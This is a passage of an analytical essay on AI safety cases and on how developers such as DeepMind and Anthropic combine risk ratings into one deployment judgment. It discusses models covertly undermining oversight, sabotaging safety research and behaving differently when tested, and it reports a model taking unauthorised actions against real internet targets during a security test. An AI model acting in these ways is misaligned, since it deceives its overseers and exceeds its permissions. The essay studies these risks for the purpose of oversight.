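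The bias may also spread to the people who check the work. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, Andrew Rae relays Leveson's suggestion that regulators come to share the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should be challenging it. Peter Ladkin asks in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same problem. A contributor to a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knows companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and sees no systematic bias in safety cases. These are the impressions of experienced people, but nobody in either discussion offers a measurement.

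Other specialists take the objection more seriously. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases but accept that the risk is credible. They reject some other criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the belief that authors write a safety case only at the end of development. That reply is weaker for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues, who include Habli, criticise AI researchers for concentrating on arguments made after development.

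Supporters of safety cases have two main remedies. The first is to require authors to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. This can work well when the authors are honest but too optimistic. However, people choose which defeaters to record, and an assumption that made them overlook a hazard can make them overlook the defeater too. A long list of doubts, each with a confident answer, could also make a weak case look thorough.

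The other remedy is to have independent reviewers challenge the safety case. The Military Aviation Authority considers it essential to have people who can criticise a safety case as well as people who can write one, and notes that organisations often neglect the critics. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser who approved the work without reading it. Outside reviewers need time, access to the underlying records and permission to disagree if they are to be useful.

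Some AI researchers share Leveson's concern. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case does collect such evidence, throughout development. The two sides largely agree about what developers should do, but disagree about whether writing a document that concludes "safe" will encourage them to do it. Neither side can settle the question with data because, as Habli and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have not established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost.

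### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro whose top claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case, and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They used Assurance 2.0 and had only limited contact with DeepMind. They consider METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports the closest related work.

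The reviewers praise the safety case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of the reasons its argument might fail, but they could not determine exactly what it covers.

| Question | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Which decision does it support? | It may have informed the deployment of Gemini 2.5 or may have been exploratory research |
| How bad is "severe harm"? | DeepMind gives no definition in the safety case |
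| What is the system? | It could be the language model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails |
| Who will use it? | The case covers "internal deployment", but Google has about 185,000 employees and DeepMind does not specify which teams |
| When does the case stop being valid? | DeepMind needs to add an explanation of which observed behaviour would invalidate it |

The reviewers had to choose their own definition of severe harm, and they set it at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Another team could choose a different threshold and reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

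The findings on scope concern both completeness and interaction. The top claim is broad, but the safety case seems to cover only harm from misalignment, where a model's aims differ from its developers'. DeepMind's wider safety framework covers three categories of risk: misuse by people, the automation of AI research, and misalignment. The reviewers point out that these categories omit combinations, such as a person misusing a misaligned model. The categories also omit mistakes, as well as harm from interactions among many AI systems, although DeepMind discusses both elsewhere. A developer could therefore have a good argument for each category without having one for the top claim.

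The reviewers also found structural faults, including poorly defined terms, unresolved defeaters and missing *side warrants*. A side warrant is the part of an argument that explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. In a safety case that goes through hazards one by one, the authors would use it to state and defend the completeness and interaction premises. Without it, readers have to supply the connection between the supported claims and the conclusion themselves.

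The review is also limited because DeepMind did not publish supporting documents, such as its records of how it identified hazards, which the reviewers acknowledge may exist. Outsiders can't tell how much the argument influenced a deployment decision, if at all, though this doesn't show that DeepMind made a poor decision. The work also took about four person-months for one safety case on one kind of risk, which is hard to repeat if a company releases a new model every few weeks.

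### Testing what decision-makers understand

Even a sound safety case is of little use if the person making the decision doesn't understand it. Barrett (who also led the DeepMind review), Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that this problem is growing. People once had to understand a system to write a good safety case for it, so the document was evidence of their understanding. Now an AI model can produce a coherent document that no person fully understands, and fast release schedules leave less time to check it.

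The proposal, from August 2026, has two parts. The first is a document called an *Understanding Basis*, which justifies the argument by showing that it is logically consistent, that it rests on facts, that its simplifications are accurate enough for the decision, and that it either agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it doesn't. The third test could expose a missing interaction claim, because treating hazards as separate is a simplification, and the document would have to show why it is accurate enough.

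The second part is a *Personal Understanding Statement*, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make a particular decision. The claim covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. The decision-maker should be able to explain, reason about, challenge and revise each of these, and predict the effects of changing it. The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether that matters.

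In a prediction test for the office assistant, an executive might have to say what would happen if outsiders could add files to the folder the assistant reads. An executive who understood the assumptions behind the three low ratings could work out the answer, but one who had seen only the ratings probably could not.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument about the risks of superhuman AI in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that the method was usable and led them to change the safety argument, the system and the decision. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them. The trials therefore show that people can write the documents, but not whether the documents lead to better decisions. Busy executives might also learn to pass the tests as a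 formality, just as the Nimrod's safety case became a paperwork exercise.

A company that builds an AI model into its product, as in the robotics example, would benefit from a safety case for the model, which it could use as part of a larger argument. Barrett and colleagues report that AI developers don't currently provide such safety cases. If they did, the company would still have to show that combining the model and the product doesn't create a new hazard, because neither supplier could have tested the combination.

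### A safety case compared with a scorecard

| | Scorecard | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions behind a low rating | Usually absent | Authors can state each one beside the claim that depends on it |
| Why the separate results justify the decision | Left to the reader, or to a rule for combining scores | Authors are supposed to explain it |
| Missing claim about interactions | Hard to notice, because the format has no place for one | A reviewer can find the gap below the top claim |
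| Evidence that the parts do not combine dangerously | Has to come from tests or analysis | Has to come from tests or analysis |
| Time needed to check it | Minutes | Up to several months |

The safety case's advantage in the third row depends on a reviewer who knows to ask what connects the claims about individual hazards to the conclusion about the whole system. GSN software will accept a diagram that concludes a system is acceptable because each of its ten hazards is acceptable, and the diagram will look finished even if nothing in it justifies that step.

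A company could lose this advantage by turning the argument back into a number. Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate how confident readers should be in a safety case's conclusion. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) reports little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually show an example with a plausible answer instead of testing the technique in an experiment or against past cases. A dashboard that showed "92% confidence" would also hide the assumptions written down in the safety case.

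A safety case can't supply missing evidence. If the office assistant's reviewers notice that nobody has supported the interaction premise, they can add the goal "the three weaknesses do not form a route to the company's files" to the diagram and mark it as undeveloped, so the decision-maker can see what remains unknown. To support or reject the claim, testers still have to try the whole route on a copy of the system and see whether a file gets out.

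## How AI developers reach and publish an overall risk judgment

With either a scorecard or a safety case, someone at the company has to judge whether the total risk is acceptable. Several AI developers publish their policies for making this judgment, and Anthropic also publishes long reports on its conclusions. Readers can use these documents to check the April 2026 finding by Ziosi and colleagues that rules for accepting the total risk are often missing or implicit.

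Other industries have methods for this step. Under a principle called "globally at least equivalent", an organisation may accept a higher risk in one place if it reduces risk by at least as much in another. For example, a railway could accept slightly more danger at one crossing if the same project removed at least as much at another. It can compare the two by counting deaths and injuries at both. AI risks have no common unit, since they include financial losses from cyberattacks, deaths from weapons, privacy violations and a gradual loss of public trust. Ziosi and colleagues also consider it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

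### What the developers' frameworks require

Developers mostly base their decisions on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that require a response. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta's 2025 framework uses thresholds as tripwires, so a model that crosses one may not be released or developed further. The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic required particular safeguards for a model that crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind uses safety cases for certain risks.

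| Developer | Risks it assesses separately | How it gets from these to one decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, with no stated method for combining categories |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse; automated AI research; misalignment | Safety cases for particular risks, with no category for combinations |
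| Anthropic | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; new types of these weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The policy requires an overall assessment, with no stated method |

All three frameworks fit the finding. OpenAI's 2023 scorecard did have an explicit rule, but it ignored combinations of lower scores.

The differences between frameworks also make the companies hard to compare. A regulator who learns that two models have crossed a biological threshold can't assume that their developers will respond the same way, or that both included a safety margin in their tests.

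### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems. A minor finding therefore matters under the policy only if it bears on one of these risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover at least four *threat models*, which are descriptions of how serious harm could occur, and must contain three kinds of judgment.

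| Judgment | What the policy asks for |
|---|---|
| Each threat model | The risk that remains after safeguards, and whether Anthropic's models have crossed a threshold |
| All the risks together | "We will provide an overall risk assessment" |
| Risks against benefits | Whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why |

The middle row quotes the entire instruction. It sets no limit on the total and gives no method for combining the four risks.

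The policy is much more specific about who decides. Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or deploy. They share the decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

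The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic relies heavily on a *marginal risk* argument. This is the argument that a company's models add little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. Each developer could be right that it adds little while the total risk remained high. The policy partly addresses this by committing Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

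Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that outsiders can't judge the conclusion. The Trust can also ask for a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that the Trust did not request one for the August 2026 report and argues that it should next time.

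Risk Reports don't accompany each release, so Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also reviewed an unreleased model, Model 2, before using it widely inside the company. That review was much shorter and consisted mostly of discussions among senior people. According to thezvi, most or all of the evidence for such reviews comes from earlier versions of the model. A review at this stage is still useful because employees may give a new model access to sensitive systems long before customers use it.

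Each Risk Report must also describe noteworthy lapses or changes in safeguards since the previous report, and what they mean for the overall level of risk. This resembles the nuclear regulator's practice of tracking the cumulative effect of small changes, except that the nuclear guide has numerical limits.

### From four ratings to one conclusion

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the new policy. Its summary gives each threat model a rating in words.

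| Threat model | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In the summary, Anthropic then says that because the risk is low for each threat model, it believes its continued development and deployment of AI pass "a societal cost-benefit test". Like a safety case, this inference needs premises about whether the threat models cover all the risks and how those risks interact.

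Four low risks may well add up to a low total. If "low" meant a chance below 1 in 1,000, the total would be below 4 in 1,000, however the four risks were related. But the summary gives no number for "low", so readers can't calculate this limit. Even with numbers, the total would cover a combination of threats only if someone had included that combination in one of the four estimates.

The February report describes some interactions between risks. Anthropic treats sabotage as a priority mainly because it could make other catastrophes more likely, for instance if a model altered the results of safety research. It is most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of such a catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%. Anthropic also warns that automated research would be more dangerous if the AI systems doing it had harmful goals. But the four ratings don't show whether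 the "very low" for automated research already includes the chance that sabotage increases that risk.

The threat models also get very different amounts of space. The chapter on sabotage is about 45 pages long and the one on automated research about five. The section with the overall assessment and the comparison of risks and benefits is less than a page long. Its brevity matters because the policy leaves this step undefined, although a short section can still contain a good argument.

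### How the August report divides misalignment risk

Anthropic's second Risk Report, a 186-page document published on 14 August 2026, is much more explicit about how Anthropic reached one of its ratings, the one for misalignment. Misalignment here covers behaviour that a fully informed person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for its models. The analysis focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2.

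Anthropic first separates misalignment that arises naturally in training from misalignment that someone creates on purpose. It then lists eight pathways from natural misalignment to catastrophe, such as sabotage of safety research or of decisions in a major government. Within those pathways, it considers misalignment it already knows about and two kinds it might have missed. These are *pervasive* misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of situations, and *context-dependent* misalignment, which would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

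For each of these, Anthropic multiplies three terms:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The risk from all eight pathways is the sum of the three results. Anthropic supports its estimates with numbered claims.

| Misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
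| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with expected harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

This is a real rule for combination, but it applies within one threat model, not across all four. The addition is sound because expected harms add up even when their causes are related. thezvi accepts the formulas as definitions but doubts that they help, since nobody knows how to measure the terms. This objection has force because no reader can multiply "high" by "low" by "low" and check that the answer is "very low".

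Multiplying the average damage by the average share that gets past safeguards can also understate the risk, because the most harmful behaviour may be the hardest to stop. Suppose nine out of ten harmful episodes would each cause 1 unit of damage, and safeguards prevent 90% of it. The tenth would cause 100 units, and safeguards prevent none. The average damage without safeguards is 10.9 units per episode, and the average of the ten episodes' shares that get through is 19%. Multiplying these figures gives 2.1 units, but the true average is 10.1, almost five times as much. The multiplication is correct only if assessors use the share of the total damage that gets through, which is 93%.

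Most of the claims in the table rest on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning abilities to secretly undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Claim 3 depends on it directly, because the fact that staff haven't seen pervasive misalignment is reassuring only if they would have seen it. Claim 4 uses a weaker version of the same reasoning, and the argument for Claim 6 also draws on Claim 1.

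The eight claims therefore share a common cause of failure, though a reader who saw separate evidence for each could easily count them as eight separate reasons for confidence. If Claim 1 were false, the chance of unknown misalignment and the share of harm that gets through would both be higher than Anthropic estimates. Anthropic multiplies these two numbers, among others, so the error in the result would be larger than the error in either.

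Anthropic states the shared premise openly, so outsiders can focus on it. thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for current models but will become less true over time. Tests can't fully settle the matter, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and behave differently.

Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is a version of the completeness premise. thezvi disagrees and considers the eight pathways a useful list that can't rule out everything else. The August analysis also excludes honest mistakes, although the February report counted such mistakes in high-stakes settings as a possible cause of sabotage. Such mistakes can still do serious damage, and thezvi argues that most of the harm in OpenAI's July incident was incidental to what its agents were trying to do.

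Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is "low". thezvi points out that the total risk therefore can't be "very low", since a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic nevertheless suggests that its arguments probably support "very low" for misalignment. Both statements could be true if the labels covered different things or had wide, overlapping ranges, but readers have no definitions to check this against.

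### The rating that rested on a missing safeguard

The August report also corrects a rating from February. Anthropic had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", partly because of *blocking classifiers*, programs that stop a model from helping anyone make such weapons. It later found that the classifiers for biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious disclosure in the report.

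The gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had used the platforms, and only the companies that supplied them had vetted them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic now believes the February rating should have been "low".

When staff rated the risk, they wrongly assumed that a safeguard covered all the relevant uses. No rule for combining ratings could have corrected this error, because every rule would have started from the same flawed rating. Staff might have caught it by listing every place where people could use the models and checking the safeguards on each.

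A single setting turned off both the classifiers that block dangerous requests and the record of what they would have flagged, so the two safeguards were not independent. Reviewers therefore had no flagged conversations from these platforms to examine, which helps explain how the gap could last for eleven months.

Anthropic then searched the conversations it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. Anthropic also argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, although the search covered only saved conversations and relied on another AI model to flag them. It doesn't justify the February rating, which was supposed to describe the risk, not the eventual outcome.

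### The rating that Anthropic raised because of uncertainty

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating for a different reason. In February it rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Its April update on Claude Mythos Preview kept the words "very low" but added that the risk was higher than for previous models. A reader who compared only the main labels would have seen no change. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

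By then, Anthropic had disclosed the July incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic says the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and that the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. rud.is reports that the institute ran the exercise 122 times across several models, and that ten runs led to actions against real targets. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the Risk Report.

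In a later report on two newer models, Anthropic attributes the higher rating to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". The revision reflects doubt about the argument as a whole, not the discovery of an error in a particular term of the formula, and suggests that Anthropic had been overconfident in the argument.

Doubt of this kind can easily outweigh the argument's own estimate. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is badly flawed and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then:

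0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595, or about 6 in 10,000

Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. An assessor who reported only the argument's result would understate the risk by a factor of six, even though the argument is probably right.

The misalignment revision also shows that evidence from one area can change the risk rating in another. Offensive cybersecurity is not one of Anthropic's four threat models, yet Anthropic changed the misalignment rating because of findings from cybersecurity tests. thezvi calls the omission odd and argues that Anthropic needs to deal with cybersecurity risk in practice, even if it isn't catastrophic enough by itself. Staff connected the cybersecurity findings to misalignment after models had attacked real organisations. They would have had less reason to look for a connection after a series of minor test failures.

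### METR's review of the automated research rating

Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material so that it could assess the February chapter on automated research. The chapter argues that there is very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

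This criticism is about the support for the rating. It does not by itself show that the risk was higher than "very low", because a weak argument can have a correct conclusion. But an inadequately supported rating is a problem for an overall judgment, because the summary combines it with the other three as if all four were equally well established, and the words "very low" don't show whether the argument behind them took five pages or 45.

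The evidence for this rating has since become harder to interpret. In February, Anthropic relied on its view that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the work fully. In its August report, Anthropic is less confident because the most concrete tests of research tasks "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Once models solve nearly everything in a test, a better model scores about the same as its predecessor.

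Anthropic now also uses a harder test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that its staff have already solved. thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so the scores understate how much of the whole workload these models can handle.

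### What the EU Code asks for

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice have to judge the overall risk as well as each individual risk, a duty that most company frameworks leave vague. They also have to explain in a model report why they decided to deploy the model. Ziosi and colleagues describe several formats that the Code allows for risk estimates, including a score, a matrix and a probability distribution. A developer may use numbers, words or both.

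This flexibility lets developers assess risks that they can't measure precisely, but it makes the overall judgment hard to check. For example, the Code has no formula for combining a risk rated "moderate" with one estimated as a 2% chance of €50 million in damage.

The Code also requires a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often leave it out. Even a developer that includes a margin for every risk can exceed a reasonable limit on total risk. Suppose it would accept a 1% chance of any one harm but sets the limit at 0.5% to be safe. With five independent risks at 0.5% each, the chance of at least one harm is about 2.5%. That is lower than the 4.9% it would have been without the margins, but the margins were not meant to limit the total.

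Margins give even less protection against a chain of weaknesses. If two safeguards each have a weakness, a developer may rate each weakness at a 0.1% risk because the other safeguard is in place. Both ratings are well below the 0.5% limit, but they are wrong if an attacker can use both weaknesses together, and the margin is not based on the size of that error. A developer that includes a margin for every risk would therefore still have to look for chains separately.

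### Expert judgment and fixed rules

Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules over several years. Its policy used to specify lists of controls for future levels of AI capability, but Anthropic now calls such lists "overly rigid". In 2024 it also stopped requiring tests chosen in advance, because they could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and its most accurate tests kept changing. Developers are now supposed to make a strong argument that their models are safe, using whatever evidence is suitable.

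The August misalignment rating is good evidence for this approach. The written argument still supported a rating of "very low", but recent incidents had made the people responsible trust it less. A rule that automatically accepted the argument's conclusion would have kept the old rating. The saturated research tests also support this approach, since a rule tied to them would have kept giving reassuring results after the tests stopped being informative.

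The argument for fixed rules is that staff make these judgments under pressure to release, and a company can nearly always find a reason why a threshold it has just crossed shouldn't count. thezvi expects that Anthropic and other leading developers would change an inconvenient threshold if crossing it seemed harmless, and argues that companies should sometimes accept the drawbacks of keeping a commitment they have come to regard as mistaken. thezvi would still let companies loosen rules when there is good evidence, but would make this much harder, especially when a release is waiting.

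Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. In July, it clarified that the research threshold does not apply if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold has been hard to define, which is a plausible reason for the changes, and its policy lists them publicly. But an outsider can't easily tell a clarification from a convenient exception.

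Aviation has a firmer rule. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US regulator, not the aircraft manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. An AI regulator could set a similar limit now, but developers lack the failure data to show that they meet it.

Some rules don't depend on such data. Anthropic already specifies who makes the decision, which threat models each report must cover, and when it must explain a lapse in safeguards. These rules leave room for judgment about the overall risk, and they gave outsiders much of the information they used to criticise the August report. But the ratings still lack definitions. Anthropic rates misalignment risk "low", thezvi would be inclined to call it "medium" based on the same report, and neither can show that the other is wrong.
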